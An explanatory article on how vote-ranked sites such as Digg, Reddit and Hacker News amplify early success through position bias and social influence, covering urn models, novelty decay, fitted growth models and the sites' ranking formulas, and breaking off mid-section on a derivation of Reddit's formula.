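# Feedback loops in popularity ranking: how vote-ranked sites amplify early success and let it fade

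## How votes, position and time act on each other

On the websites Digg, Reddit and Hacker News, users submit links, pictures or short texts, other users vote on them, and software places items with many votes near the top of the page. Digg started in 2004 and Reddit in 2005, both for a general public. Hacker News, which the startup investor Y Combinator opened in 2007, is mostly about programming and technology. Ordering items by the votes, downloads or clicks they have already received is called popularity ranking. Bestseller lists and music charts work the same way.

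The order of the page also affects the voting. Readers start at the top and many stop soon after, so items near the top get more readers and therefore more votes. An item's vote count depends on both how much people liked it and how many people saw it, and the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The life of a post

On Hacker News, a new story starts at the top of a chronological list, the "new" page, and moves down as others arrive. Few people read that page. *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News*, a proposal by Social Protocols based on several months of minute-by-minute records of the site, estimates that the story in 40th place on the new page receives about 0.05 percent of all upvotes, or roughly one every three hours. A story enters the main ranking, which begins with the front page, only when its score passes a minimum, and most never do. *Popularity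 and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) covers roughly two weeks in 2014, when users posted about 5,000 stories and only 1,500 reached the main ranking.

A story's starting position strongly affects how many votes it ends up with, and that position depends partly on luck. Stoddard compared stories that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Because these stories were nearly identical in score and age, their starting positions depended on the scores and ages of the other stories in the ranking at that moment. The ranking shows 30 stories per page. Stories that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. The first page's advantage remained after Stoddard allowed for the hour and day of submission.

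A story on the front page can then climb. According to Social Protocols, the story in first place gets 10.2 percent of all upvotes on the site, second place 6.1 percent, tenth place 2.4 percent and 40th place 0.4 percent. These figures overstate the effect of position alone, because stories that people like more also tend to rise. Still, votes clearly make a story more visible, and visibility brings it more votes, in a reinforcing loop.

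The reinforcing loop does not run for long. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded the top 100 posts of r/popular, Reddit's feed of active posts from most of its communities, every two minutes for about 11 months. The average post stayed in the top 100 for 6.1 hours. Damping here means anything that slows the loop and eventually reverses a post's rise.

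### Position bias and social influence

Votes can lead to more votes in two ways. One is position bias, the tendency to notice and choose items near the top of a list regardless of what they are. The other is social influence, the effect on a person's choice of seeing what others have chosen. On a live site the two nearly always occur together, because the top post usually also has a high displayed vote count, so separating their effects requires an experiment.

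Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to recommend stories from a list of 100 science items. They showed no vote counts, which removed social influence. For one group of 199 people, they shuffled the list separately for each person, so no story had a lasting advantage. The top of the list still got about five times as much attention as places further down. For other groups, they ordered the list by votes, still hiding the counts, and early leads grew. Position bias can therefore drive the loop alone, so hiding vote counts would not stop it on a site that still ranked by votes.

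In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues found a smaller effect of position on Reddit posts than Lerman and Hogg had found in their work. They showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of ten posts from r/popular and asked which ones they would want to read. Different people saw the same ten posts rotated into different places, and only some saw the upvote and comment counts. A post in places six to ten had about 40 percent lower odds of selection than the same post in first place. Ten posts take much less scrolling than a hundred, which may explain the smaller drop. Only 27 of the 585 users named position as one of their reasons for choosing posts.

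Showing the counts made no reliable difference. The estimated effect was a 14 percent rise in the odds of selection, but the 95 percent interval ran from a 23 percent fall to a 63 percent rise, so a fair amount of social influence is still possible. All the posts had also already reached Reddit's top ten, so the counts may have done little to distinguish them.

Counts seem to matter when people know nothing else about the items. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed data from a music experiment in which about 14,000 people could listen to unknown songs and download them. Visible download counts affected which songs people tried, but had no detectable effect on whether they downloaded a song after listening to it. Judging the item itself may do less to limit the influence of counts on a news site, where many people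 vote on the headline. Earlier research that Chan and colleagues cite found that users voted on 73 percent of posts without reading them.

### The loop as an urn

The Pólya urn, a simple game of chance, shows what the loop can do when posts don't differ in merit. Two equally good posts, A and B, start with one vote each. Every new voter picks a post with probability equal to its current share of the votes, so the first voter is equally likely to pick either. If A gets that vote, it has two of the three votes, and the next voter picks A with probability 2/3. If A wins again, the probability rises to 3/4.

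The chance that A takes all of the first eight new votes is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 = 1/9.

An even split of four votes each also has probability 1/9, because four votes for A and four for B can arrive in 70 orders, each with probability 1/630. The same calculation gives 1/9 for each of the nine possible splits, from 8–0 to 0–8. If the voters tossed fair coins instead, the even split would be the most common result and a very lopsided one would be rare.

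| Split of the eight new votes | Votes follow current share | Voters toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| 8–0, either way | 22.2% | 0.8% |
| 7–1, either way | 22.2% | 6.3% |
| 6–2, either way | 22.2% | 21.9% |
| 5–3, either way | 22.2% | 43.8% |
| 4–4 | 11.1% | 27.3% |

The probability that one of the two posts takes at least seven of the eight new votes is 4/9, or 44 percent, compared with 7 percent if coin tosses decided the votes. The early votes cause most of this imbalance. The first new vote moves a post's share from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Over a long run of votes, the post that wins the first new vote finishes ahead three times out of four.

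Voters on a real site respond more to an item's rank than to its exact share of the votes. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) analyzed this case mathematically in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*. In one example, each item has a fixed pull plus a bonus for its current rank. Suppose A and B each have a pull of 1 and the leader gets a bonus of 1. The leader's total pull is then 2 against 1, so it wins each new vote with probability 2/3. Analytis and colleagues proved that the order in such a process eventually becomes permanent. The final shares are therefore always two thirds and one third, and chance determines only which item gets the larger share.

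A weaker post can also stay at the top permanently if the leader's bonus is larger than the gap in pull. For example, a leader with a pull of 1 and a bonus of 1 has a total of 2, so it can stay ahead of a rival with a pull of 1.5 forever. The same bonus is too small to keep it ahead forever if the rival has a pull of 3.

### What slows the loop

Items in these urn models don't age, so a lead can last forever. On Reddit and Hacker News a lead lasts for hours, and three kinds of damping explain most of the difference.

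Novelty decay is the decline over time in the rate at which people who see an item vote for it. News goes stale, and regular visitors who were going to vote have already done so. Researchers have measured this decline closely on Digg. For Hacker News, Social Protocols fitted a curve in which the rate falls as a story's exposure grows. On that curve, the rate halves once a story has had enough exposure for an average story to earn about 93 votes, which takes around 80 minutes at the top of the front page.

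The ranking rule also moves items below newer ones, even when readers still like them as much as ever. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the basic algorithm divides a story's points by a power of the time since submission. Age has a larger exponent than points, as *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) notes, so every score eventually falls close to zero, however many votes the story has.

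Reddit does not disclose how it ranks posts on r/popular, but an audit by Chan and colleagues found the same opposition between votes and age. They estimated that doubling a post's votes from the last ten minutes was associated with 161 percent higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, while doubling its age was associated with 39 percent lower odds. These are correlations, so they do not establish how the ranking rule itself uses votes or age.

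The third kind is limited attention. Readers look at only the few items at the top, which helps the leader. Limited attention also makes any drop in rank more damaging. A Hacker News story that falls from the first page to the second loses most of its audience at once, so it gets few new votes and falls further.

In Reddit's world news community, hits mostly brought extra comments rather than drawing them away from other posts. Medo and Rozanova (2026), in *Measuring the impact of hits*, studied the 25 posts there with the most comments from the first three months of 2018. When a hit peaked, commenting on all other posts together briefly dropped by about 40 percent. Over the longer window, activity on the other posts fell to 0.95 times its previous level from one interval to the next when a hit appeared and 0.97 times when none did, a difference well within chance. Total commenting rose about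 three and a half times, with nearly all of the increase on the hit. Comments are not votes, and 25 hits make a small sample, but readers in this community seem not to have had a fixed amount of attention to divide among posts.

### Appeal

To ask whether the loop rewards the right items, one needs a measure of merit that the loop has not touched. Appeal is how often people choose an item when they see no vote counts and its position gives it no advantage. Many papers call this quality. (Krumme and colleagues use the word "appeal" more narrowly, for the pull of a song's title before anyone has heard the song.)

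A post's popularity doesn't measure its appeal, which is the share of people who vote for it after seeing it. Suppose 100 people see one post and 40 vote for it, while 600 people see another and 60 vote for it. The second post has more votes, but its appeal is only 10 percent, compared with 40 percent for the first. Ranking by votes puts the less appealing post on top, which then brings it still more readers. Using votes to measure merit would also make it true by definition that the best posts always win.

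Appeal is hard to measure in practice because sites record votes but seldom know who actually looked at an item. Lerman and Hogg avoided this problem by showing stories in random order. Over enough people, every story spends about equal time in every position, so the fraction of people who vote for it is a fair estimate of its appeal. Among their 100 stories, appeal varied by about a factor of four. Appeal depends on the population as well as the story, so programmers and sports fans would give the same stories different values, and this kind of experiment can't show which group has better taste.

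### Inequality and unpredictability

Inequality is how unevenly the votes are spread over the items. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all items have the same number of votes, towards 1, when a single item has nearly all the votes. It equals the average absolute difference in votes across all ordered pairs of items, including each item paired with itself, divided by twice the mean number of votes per item.

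If four posts have 70, 20, 10 and 0 votes, the six pairs differ by 50, 60, 70, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 220. Each pair counts in both directions, giving 440, and each post differs from itself by 0, so the average over all 16 combinations is 27.5. The Gini coefficient is this average divided by twice the mean of 25 votes, or 27.5 / 50 = 0.55. Votes of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would give 0.25. If one post took all 100 votes, the coefficient would be 0.75, the maximum for four posts. The maximum for 100 posts is 0.99.

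Some posts are more appealing than others, so popularity would be somewhat unequal even without a feedback loop. A high Gini coefficient is therefore evidence of a reinforcing loop only if it is higher than the coefficient for the same posts shown in random order with vote counts hidden.

Unpredictability is how much an item's success differs between repeated runs that start from the same conditions. Suppose new voters vote on the four posts and the result is again 70, 20, 10 and 0. The votes are just as unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.55, whether the same post gets the 70 votes each time or a different one does, but the winner is predictable only in the first case. Lerman and Hogg saw something close to the second case when they ran their ordering by votes twice. The two runs had the same Gini coefficient, but different stories came out on top.

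A live site has only one history, so its records directly show how unequal success is but give only limited evidence of how unpredictable it is. Social Protocols found a story that users submitted to Hacker News three times in two days. The first two submissions got 6 upvotes in total, and the third got 437. This is only one case, and the time of day and the other stories on the page differed each time. Measuring unpredictability properly requires "parallel worlds", separate groups who see the same items but only their own group's votes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts used this design in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

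## Digg, 2006 to 2008: measuring growth and decay

Digg selected front-page stories by votes but ordered them by time. New submissions went to a section called "Upcoming Stories", which listed the newest first and where other users could vote for, or "digg", them. A story that collected enough votes quickly enough moved to the front page. Otherwise, it dropped out of the section after about 24 hours. Digg kept the exact rule secret, but Hogg and Lerman (2009), in *Stochastic Models of User-Contributory Web Sites*, found no front-page story with fewer than 44 votes in May 2006 and no upcoming story with more than 42, so a threshold of about 40 fits that month well.

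The front page showed the 15 most recently promoted stories, newest first. Each promotion moved the others down one place and pushed the last one onto a second page. Lerman and Hogg (2010), in *Using Stochastic Models to Describe and Predict Social Dynamics of Web Users*, estimated that in May 2006 users submitted about 54 stories an hour and Digg promoted 2.7 an hour. At those rates, a submission left the first page of the upcoming list after about 17 minutes, while a promoted story stayed on the front page for about five and a half hours.

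On Digg, votes helped a story attract more votes by getting it promoted, raising the number beside its headline and sometimes putting it into a "Top 10" list at the side of the front page. They also spread it through the friends lists, where users saw what the people they followed had submitted or voted for. Extra votes could not lift a story from fifth place to first, as they can on a page sorted by votes. Of the channels that did exist, promotion mattered most. Szabo and Huberman (2008) found in *Predicting the popularity of online content* that 72 percent of all votes in the second half of 2007 went to promoted stories.

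### How many votes the stories got

In *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007), Wu and Huberman used Digg to measure how a large population's attention grows and fades. They collected final vote counts for all 29,864 stories that reached the front page in 2006 and minute-by-minute counts for 1,110 stories from January 2007.

The final counts were very uneven, but their logarithms formed nearly a bell curve, so the counts approximately followed a log-normal distribution. The natural logarithms had a mean of 6.546 and a standard deviation of 0.6626. This mean corresponds to a median of about 700 votes (e^6.546), and the standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 1.94 (e^0.6626). Dividing and multiplying the median by that factor gives the range in which about two thirds of the stories should have finished, 360 to 1,350 votes. The average is higher than the median, at about 870, because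 a few stories did extremely well.

A curve with these two values predicts that 29 percent of stories get more than 1,000 votes. *Analysis of Social Voting Patterns on Digg* (2008) reports about 30 percent in a separate sample. *What Stops Social Epidemics?* (2011) reports a very similar distribution in another set of Digg stories, so 2006 was not an unusual year.

The fit is slightly off at the top, where there were more big hits than the curve predicts. Wu and Huberman attribute this to Digg's lists of top stories, including the most popular of the last 30 and 365 days, which kept successful stories in view long after they had left the front page.

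This curve has a moderate Gini coefficient of about 0.36, but the data include only stories that Digg had already promoted. Most submissions were never promoted, and many ended with only their submitter's vote, so votes were spread much more unevenly across all submissions.

### Growth by multiplication

To explain the curve, Wu and Huberman proposed a model in which a story's votes grow by a random percentage each minute, and the percentage shrinks as the story ages:

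N(t) = (1 + r(t)X(t)) × N(t − 1)

N(t) is the number of votes after t minutes on the front page. X(t) is a random positive number, the fraction by which the votes would grow in that minute if the story were completely fresh. The damping factor r(t) starts at 1 and falls towards 0. When X is 0.04 and r is 0.5, a story with 500 votes grows by 2 percent, to 510 votes.

The reasoning behind the multiplication is that people who know a story tell others, so more votes mean more people spreading it. Huberman told Zyga (2007), in *Researchers Study Digg.com to Investigate Collective Attention*, that only a random fraction of those who hear about a story will read it and vote for it.

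The log-normal distribution follows in three steps. Applying the rule minute after minute gives a product:

N(t) = N(0) × (1 + r(1)X(1)) × (1 + r(2)X(2)) × … × (1 + r(t)X(t))

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. When x is small, the logarithm of 1 + x is nearly x itself (for 2 percent growth it is 0.0198), so

log N(t) − log N(0) ≈ r(1)X(1) + r(2)X(2) + … + r(t)X(t)

The right-hand side adds up many small, independent random amounts, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. If the logarithm of N is normal, N is log-normal. This works only if many minutes contribute noticeably to the sum. If r fell to nearly zero after two or three minutes, the shape of the result would depend on the distribution of X.

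The effect of damping is easiest to see without the randomness. Suppose a story starts with 100 votes and grows by 10 percent in the first step. After that, the growth rate either stays at 10 percent or halves at each step, to 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on.

| Step | Votes without damping | Votes with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 |
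| 5 | 161 | 121 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 |

The damped story levels off near 1.21 times its starting votes, however long it stays up. The undamped story reaches 2.59 times its starting votes after ten steps and keeps growing. In the model, a story's final total therefore depends on how much it grows before r decays.

### The straight-line test

Many processes can produce something close to a log-normal distribution, so Wu and Huberman tested a further prediction. For every minute of the first 24 hours, they calculated how much the logarithm of each story's votes had grown since promotion. They took the mean and variance of this growth over the 1,110 stories and plotted one against the other. According to their derivation, both should grow in proportion to the sum of the r values so far, which would put all 1,440 points on one straight line through the origin. The points lay roughly on such a line,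 with a slope of 6.947.

When the mean logarithmic growth reaches 1, the typical story has multiplied its votes by 2.7. The slope of 6.947 implies a variance of 1/6.947, or 0.144, at that point, and so a standard deviation of 0.38. A story one standard deviation above the typical one therefore has about 1.46 times as many votes.

But the derivation contains an error. Multiplying a random number by r multiplies its variance by r squared, but the published formula uses r. With the correct formula and the measured decay, the variance would reach about 85 percent of its final value within an hour, when the mean growth was still below half of its final value, so the points would form a curve. The straight line in the Digg data is real, but it doesn't support the model as written. It fits a version in which the variance of each minute's growth falls in proportion to r.

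### How fast growth slowed

The minute-by-minute counts also gave Wu and Huberman the shape of r(t). They divided the average logarithmic growth in each minute by the growth in the first minute, and found that this curve fitted well:

r(t) = exp(−0.4 × t^0.4), with t in minutes

This is called a stretched exponential. It falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. On the fitted curve, r is 0.37 after ten minutes, 0.13 after an hour and 0.07 after two hours. After three hours it is 0.04, slightly above the measured value, which was below 0.03.

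Wu and Huberman report a half-life of 69 minutes, the time by which half of the total area under the growth-rate curve has accumulated. The growth rate itself halves in only about four minutes. The two half-lives would be equal for an ordinary exponential, such as radioactive decay. Here they differ greatly because the steep initial drop is followed by a long tail, whose small amounts of growth add up. The total area is equivalent to about 33 minutes at the initial rate.

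The stretched shape may come from averaging. Zyga explains that individual stories tend to fade exponentially, but at different speeds depending on their topic and the time of day, and a mixture of fast and slow exponentials looks stretched. The exact formula is also uncertain. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2012), in *Why does attention to web articles fall with time?*, judged from the published graph that a simple power law, 1/t^1.5, would fit almost as well, although Wu and Huberman's own plots show a faster fall than a power law.

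### A simulated front page

In a second paper, Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Popularity, Novelty and Attention*, added position to the model. Each of the 15 places on the front page got its own factor, a, which multiplies the growth rate:

N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + a × r(t)X(t)), where X(t) now has a mean of 1

The researchers tracked how fast votes grew in each position on the page, using 1,220 measurements for first place alone. The growth factor was 0.120 for first place and 0.106 for second, and it averaged 0.08 over the whole page. A completely fresh story would therefore gain about 12 percent more votes a minute in first place and 10.6 percent in second.

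Wu and Huberman then used these values in a simulation to find out which order of stories would bring in the most votes. The simulated page started with 15 stories with one vote each. In every five-minute step, the program sorted the stories by a given rule and gave each one new votes according to the formula. A new story arrived every 20 minutes on average, and each time the lowest-ranked story was permanently removed. The program ran for 100,000 steps, or almost a year of simulated time.

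| Order of the page | Total votes |
|---|---|
| Newest first, as on Digg | 514,315 |
| Most votes first | 355 |
| Most expected votes in the next step first | 452,402 |
| Weighted mix of votes and freshness | 556,444 |

Sorting purely by votes, with no allowance for age, did so badly in this simulation because the page froze. A new story arrives with one vote, while every story already on the page has more than one after the first step, so the new story ranks last and drops out immediately. The original 15 stories keep their places forever, their r falls almost to zero, and they stop gaining votes after an average of about 24 each.

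The third rule ranks stories by N × r, their votes multiplied by their remaining freshness. Apart from the effect of position, this is proportional to the number of votes the model predicts for the next step. The fourth rule gives votes less weight, ranking by N^0.6 × r. A two-hour-old story with 600 votes outranks a ten-minute-old story with 100 under the third rule, by 40 to 37, but the newer story ranks higher under the fourth, by 5.8 to 3.1. Wu and Huberman did not search for the best exponent, but 0.6 already beat newest-first ranking by 8.2 percent.

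These results depend heavily on how fast freshness decays. Wu and Huberman repeated the simulation with different values of beta, the exponent of t in the formula for r. A lower beta means slower decay. Above about 0.34, newest-first collected slightly more votes than the third rule and far more than sorting by votes. Below about 0.33, the third rule and sorting by votes both did much better than newest-first. The best simple order therefore changes near 0.335, which is not far from Digg's measured 0.4.

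The switch is so sharp because votes grow multiplicatively. Lowering beta from 0.4 to 0.335 raises the area under the decay curve from 33 to 91 minutes. With the average position factor, that raises a story's final total from about 14 to about 1,400 times its starting votes. Keeping old stories on the page then yields a large number of votes, even if no new story ever gets in.

A longer simulation also favors newest-first, because a frozen page eventually stops collecting votes while newest-first continues to collect them at a steady rate. Real sites have a limited number of readers, and including that limit in the formula would reduce the very large totals at low beta. Because the simulated stories all had the same appeal, the totals show which order produces the most voting but not whether the better stories reach the top.

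### Does r(t) measure novelty?

Wu and Huberman measured a story's growth in votes relative to the votes it already had. They called r(t) a novelty factor, but relative growth can fall for reasons other than fading novelty. Novelty decay concerns only the people who see a story, and Digg's public data did not show who had seen it.

One factor is position, because a story moved down the page as it aged and fewer people saw it. The 2007 paper mentions this loss of visibility as a cause of the slowdown, but its model puts the whole slowdown into r. The paper also notes that the 69-minute half-life matches the one or two hours that a story usually spent on the front page. That stay seems too short for the promotion rate. In the 2008 simulation, the front page has 15 places and gains a new story every 20 minutes, so a story stays for five hours. It moves down only about three places in its first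 hour, so position alone can't explain a growth rate that halves in four minutes.

The way the model measures growth may explain more of the decline. Suppose a story reaches the front page with 50 votes and gains a steady three votes a minute. It grows by 6 percent in the first minute, but after 50 minutes it has 200 votes, and three more add only 1.5 percent. The measured r would have fallen to a quarter of its starting value, although votes were still arriving at the same rate. That steady rate is a sign of fading interest if votes come from earlier voters spreading the word. But if they come from visitors browsing the front page, there is no reason to expect the rate to rise with the story's total.

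The 2008 paper seems to offer a cleaner test because it compares stories of different ages in the same position on the page. Growth in the first position fell with age. However, Wu and Huberman fitted only the position factors to these data and took the decay curve from the earlier paper. That curve came from stories that were moving down the page, so it may already include some loss of position, in which case the 2008 model counts that loss twice.

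The older stories in first place are also a biased sample. A story stayed in first place for a long time only when Digg promoted few others, and both promotions and votes slowed at night. Szabo and Huberman found that a story promoted at noon got about 400 votes in its first two hours, compared with 200 for one promoted at midnight. Some of the older stories in first place may have grown slowly just because few people were awake.

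### Hogg and Lerman's alternative

Hogg and Lerman built a model of Digg in which stories do not lose their novelty at all. Each story has a fixed level of interest, the probability that a user who sees it will vote for it. This is close to appeal, although Digg's users could see the vote counts. The votes then depend on how many people find the story:

votes per hour = interest × (readers from the front page + readers from the upcoming list + readers from friends lists)

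The first two terms depend on where the story appears. In the model, about 600 users visit the site each hour, and 30 percent of them look at the upcoming list. Hogg and Lerman had no records of what people viewed, so they used a general model of web browsing in which users keep turning pages as long as it seems worth the effort. With the values they chose, about one user in six goes beyond the first page of a list. A promoted story therefore loses most of its readers over five or six hours, as newer stories push it down.

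The third term covers the friends lists. Every vote shows the story to the voter's followers, whom Digg called fans. Early votes reach the most new people, because later voters tend to share followers with earlier ones. On average the first vote adds 51 potential readers and the tenth about 12. These readers matter most before promotion, when hardly anyone else can find the story.

The table shows how much of the measured decay such a model could produce. It starts when a story with an interest of 0.28, the same as one that Hogg and Lerman describe, reaches the front page with 40 votes. The calculation uses their values but leaves out the friends lists.

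| Time since promotion | Votes | New votes per minute | Growth per minute | Growth relative to start | Wu and Huberman's r(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 40 | 2.8 | 7.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 201 | 2.3 | 1.2% | 17% | 13% |
| 2 hours | 316 | 1.6 | 0.5% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 hours | 392 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 4% | 4% |

The last two columns are close, although the story's interest never changes. The agreement is partly luck, since a story with an interest of 0.19 would still have 22 percent of its starting growth rate after one hour and 10 percent after two. But the calculation shows that r can fall steeply without readers losing interest. In the first hour, most of the fall comes from dividing by a growing number of votes. The story's loss of position adds more later.

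Hogg and Lerman tested their model on 2,152 stories from May 2006, of which Digg had promoted 510. It correctly classified 95 percent of the stories as promoted or not, and its vote counts for the promoted stories were typically off by 14 percent. These figures make the model look somewhat better than it is, because Hogg and Lerman set each story's interest to match that story's own votes. When they estimated interest from only the first four observations, the error rose to 34 percent.

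The friends lists gave well-connected users an advantage. Among six examples in the paper, a story with an interest of 0.51, submitted by a user with 5 fans, reached the front page and finished with 2,229 votes. Another story had an interest of only 0.19, but its submitter had 160 fans, and it also reached the front page, finishing with 740 votes. A large following could therefore get a weaker story promoted, but the story did less well once the general public saw it.

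Lerman and Hogg extended the model in 2010 to let fans of earlier voters differ from other users in their interest in a story. For the median story, fans were about nine times as likely to vote as other people who saw it. This explains why stories with many early votes from fans tended to end up less popular. Ten early votes from strangers, who could hardly find the story, are better evidence of wide appeal than ten from fans, who saw it automatically.

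The extended model used a story's first ten votes to predict whether it would reach 500, and was wrong for 18 percent of stories. Projecting the early voting rate forward was wrong for 29 percent. Always predicting success would have been wrong for only 23 percent, because 137 of the 178 stories reached 500 votes. When the model used the first 216 votes, its error rate fell to 10 percent.

A later version of the model restored part of the reinforcing loop. Hogg and Lerman (2012), in *Social Dynamics of Digg*, studied 3,553 promoted stories from June 2009, with more than 3 million votes. Many votes came after a story had moved far down the chronological list, and a good share of these went to stories near the top of another list, the most popular of the last 24 hours. Votes raised a story's position on that list. The model therefore lets a reader find a story through either list, through friends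 or in some other way, and a story with many votes stays visible for longer.

### Luck or interest

The two models also give different explanations for why some stories got ten times as many votes as others. In Wu and Huberman's model, all stories are alike, and the differences come from random growth that accumulates minute by minute. If the same stories ran again, different ones would get the most votes. In Hogg and Lerman's model, much of the difference comes from the stories themselves. They found that interest also had a log-normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.47 on the logarithmic scale, so the log-normal distribution of votes could simply reflect the distribution of interest.

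The distribution of final votes can't show whether a story succeeded through early luck or because it was interesting, since both explanations produce the same shape. Szabo and Huberman found a correlation of 0.90 between the logarithms of a story's votes about an hour after promotion and 30 days later, after excluding the 11 percent of stories that had stopped growing unusually early. This correlation also fits both explanations, because a story that was lucky in its first hour would keep its lead under Wu and Huberman's model, and an interesting story would keep gaining votes under the other.

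In Hogg and Lerman's account, a story's votes also depended on much besides interest in the story. An early vote from someone with an exceptionally large following could change a story's course, and their models could not predict such cases because they used the average number of followers. In the 2012 version, predictions made at promotion had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the votes stories later got from people outside the friends network. Two hours after promotion, the correlation was 0.85. Lerman and Hogg thought it reasonable to assume that a similar set of stories, submitted on another day, would end with very different individual totals.

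### Evidence on fading interest from other sites

Simkin and Roychowdhury also favored declining visibility over fading novelty as the explanation for falling traffic. They studied 151 blog entries and news articles on 111 websites and found that traffic fell as a power of time. The speed of the fall varied widely between sites but was nearly the same for different entries on the same blog. One site added a link to the top of a list every day. Two of its links differed in popularity by a factor of 1.5, yet their traffic faded at rates within 1 percent of each other. This would be expected if the fall depends on a link's place in the list, but interest could also fade at similar rates for entries with the same readers.

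They also criticized Hogg and Lerman's 2009 model, arguing that it makes votes fall only as 1/t^0.5, much too slowly for Digg. That rate holds for a special case of the browsing model, in which users have no overall tendency to lose interest as they turn the pages. The values Hogg and Lerman used for Digg include such a tendency, which makes readership fall much faster on later pages.

Hodas and Lerman (2013) ran a more direct test in *Attention and Visibility in an Information-Rich World*. They found that among Twitter users who had received a link exactly once, the link's age made little difference, between one and ten days, to how likely they were to pass it on. People responded mostly within minutes of a message's arrival, but that is also when it was near the top of their screen. The same method showed no decline on Digg either, but Hodas and Lerman considered that evidence weak because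 it covered only the period before promotion, at most 24 hours. They excluded front-page votes, so their study doesn't test the hours in which Wu and Huberman saw growth collapse.

Some novelty decay still seems likely. The Hacker News curve from Social Protocols adjusts for a story's rank and also declines, though far more slowly than r(t). Hogg and Lerman modeled roughly the first day or two after submission, and in 2012 they accepted that over longer periods stories could also get fewer votes because they had become "old news".

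## Hacker News and Reddit: decay written into the formula

On Digg's front page, a story sank as newer ones arrived, however many votes it had. Hacker News and Reddit instead rank posts by a score that combines votes with age. The formula determines how long a post with many votes can stay above newer ones.

### The Hacker News score

Hacker News published a version of its code together with Arc, the programming language it uses. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula*, an analysis of that code, gives the score of a story as

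score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Subtracting one cancels the submitter's own vote, so a new story starts at zero. The exponent of 0.8 makes each further vote worth slightly less than the one before. The two extra hours in the denominator keep a story only minutes old from rising to the top after a vote or two. The exponent of 1.8, which the code calls "gravity", controls how fast a story sinks. The penalties are factors below 1 that apply only to some stories.

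Only the order of the scores matters, so raising all of them to the power 1/0.8 leaves the ranking unchanged. Without penalties, the formula then becomes (votes − 1) / (age + 2)^2.25. An earlier version of the code used an exponent of 1.4 there, so the later formula makes stories sink much faster.

Even if readers keep voting for a story at a steady rate, the formula makes its score peak about 1.6 hours after submission and then decline. In *How Hacker News ranking really works*, Ken Shirriff tracked the top 60 stories for several days in November 2013 and found steeper peaks, because stories got most of their votes in the first hour or two and the slowdown in voting added to the formula's decay.

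Because every score falls continuously, an exact ranking would need constant recalculation. Shirriff explains that the software instead updated a story's place when someone voted for it. Every 30 seconds it also updated a randomly chosen story from the top 50. A story that had stopped getting votes would wait 25 minutes on average for an update, and could stay too high on the page until then.

### Reddit's hot score

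Reddit also used to publish its code. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the classic "hot" score is

score = log10(upvotes − downvotes) + submission time in seconds / 45,000

Submission time is counted from a fixed moment in December 2005. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post scores one point higher than a post with the same votes submitted 12.5 hours earlier. The older post needs ten times as many net votes to make up that point.

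The logarithm gives early votes far more weight than later ones. Going from one net vote to two lifts a post as much as being 3 hours and 46 minutes newer would, while going from 99 to 100 lifts it only as much as being about three minutes newer. If downvotes outnumber upvotes, the formula subtracts the logarithm of the difference, so a post with ten more downvotes than upvotes ranks as if it were 12.5 hours older.

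Reddit's formula does not include the current time. Miller (2015) points out in *Deriving the Reddit Formula* that new posts start with more points, rather than old posts losing them. The gap between two posts' scores stays the same until somebody votes on one of them, so Reddit can store each score and recalculate it only after a vote.

### The same two posts under both rules

Suppose one post has 101 votes after 8 hours and another has 11 votes after 1 hour, with no downvotes or penalties. The Reddit scores in the table use submission times counted back from the present, which lowers both scores by the same amount and doesn't affect their order.

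| | 101 votes, 8 hours old | 11 votes, 1 hour old | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 39.8 / 63.1 = 0.63 | 6.3 / 7.2 = 0.87 | newer post |
| Reddit | 2.00 − 0.64 = 1.36 | 1.04 − 0.08 = 0.96 | older post |

On Reddit, having ten times as many votes offsets a 12.5-hour difference in age. The older post has about nine times as many votes, which offsets about 12 hours, and it is only 7 hours older, so it ranks higher.

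The two rules are similar if we take the logarithm of the Hacker News score, which, again without penalties, is 0.8 × log(votes − 1) − 1.8 × log(age + 2). Both rules then combine the logarithm of the votes with a time term, as does the weighted index that Wu and Huberman tried in their Digg simulation. Reddit's time term grows by the same amount every hour. The Hacker News term is a logarithm of age, so an extra hour lowers a new story's score much more than an old one's.

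Two Hacker News stories can swap places without any new votes, because the newer story's age grows faster in relative terms. In the example, the newer story leads at first, but if nobody votes on either, the older one retakes the lead after 56 minutes.

The next table shows how many votes an older post needs to draw level with the one-hour-old post and its 11 votes.

| Age of the older post | Hacker News | Reddit |
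|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 49 | 19 |
| 8 hours | 151 | 40 |
| 24 hours | 1,290 | 760 |
| 48 hours | 5,600 | 63,000 |

Hacker News penalizes age more than Reddit does for a little over a day, after which Reddit's penalty becomes much larger. Few posts could last two days under Reddit's hot formula. Even on r/popular, the median score in the snapshots that Chan and colleagues analyzed was about 13,700.

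### Deriving a formula from readers' habits

The constants in these formulas look arbitrary, and Miller tried to find out what assumptions about readers would produce Reddit's. In Miller's model, people reload the page at random times, once every S hours on average. A reader gains 1 from a new story they like, loses 1 from a new story they dislike, and gets nothing from a story they have already seen. The page should start with the stories with the highest expected gain for the next visitor.

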